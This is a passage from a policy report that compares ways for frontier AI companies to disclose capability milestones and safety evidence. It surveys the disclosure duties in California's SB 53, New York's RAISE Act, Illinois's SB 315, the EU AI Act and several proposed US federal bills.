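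| Algorithmic security | Auditors on the site | Auditors on the site | Auditors on the site | Auditors on the site |
| Report to government alone | Officials with the evidence | Officials who can also test the model | Officials who can also test the model | Officials with internal records |

Reviewers with enough access can check every kind of claim in the table, so checking does not in general require public disclosure. Public disclosure is necessary if the public is to check the claims for itself, but a milestone notice is not enough for that. People can learn from the notice that there is something to check, and then ask for evidence or see that none has appeared. Reviewers cannot review a company they have never heard of, or a model the company never mentions to them.

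A reasonable combination would be a public notice that names the company, published evidence with the dangerous parts removed, and access to the model and the removed material for reviewers the company did not choose. The notice would stop a company from hiding a model's existence from its reviewers. The published evidence would let others judge both the company and the reviewers. This combination would not solve the problem METR had in November, when the evidence that mattered most was also what the company least wanted to publish.

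### What the law requires

Governments have mostly chosen a mix of published safety plans and confidential reports. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. In Europe, the rules come from the AI Act and its Code of Practice.

| Rules | What companies must tell the public | What they must tell government |
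|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Their safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it | Summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Their safety framework | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks | That a model has reached a set amount of training computation, within two weeks, and a full model report by the time it goes on sale |

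SB 53 applies most of these duties only to large developers. It lets them remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company must publish its report when it makes a model available to others. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its own employees use, but it must cover internal use in its confidential summaries.

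Illinois's law resembles the other two states' but is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits give an outsider a reason to see confidential evidence every year, even if the company would not have invited one.

The European duty to notify is the closest of these to milestone disclosure. A company has to tell the European Commission when it knows that a model will reach 10^25 calculations in training, which can be well before release. But this threshold measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do, and leading models passed it years ago. The Commission must keep a public list of these models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the Act sets no deadline for adding a model.

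By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Fist and Khan describe the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, before its sponsors revised it. That version would require developers to publish a framework explaining how they weigh the risks before using a model internally, send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of those risks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those two bills would give officials much more to check than a written summary does. But requiring approval only at release would not address the risks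 of a model that a company had already been using internally for months.

None of the duties described here would make a company tell the public that an unreleased model had reached a particular capability. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a smaller federal bill introduced in June 2026, comes closer. It would require a report to the government on an internal model that had, without prompting, "demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research.

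Fist and Khan would legally require companies to publish only how they manage risk and what principles they train their models to follow. They would rely on employees and industry bodies to press for the rest, including how fast models are improving and how much of the companies' research is done by AI. Each company could therefore decide whether to publish the claim that METR spent 11 weeks studying, and the evidence for it.

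Investors may get more information than regulators. Anthropic announced in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. But the announcement contained no data that anyone could use to check the claim, and a company that stays private does not have to file a prospectus.
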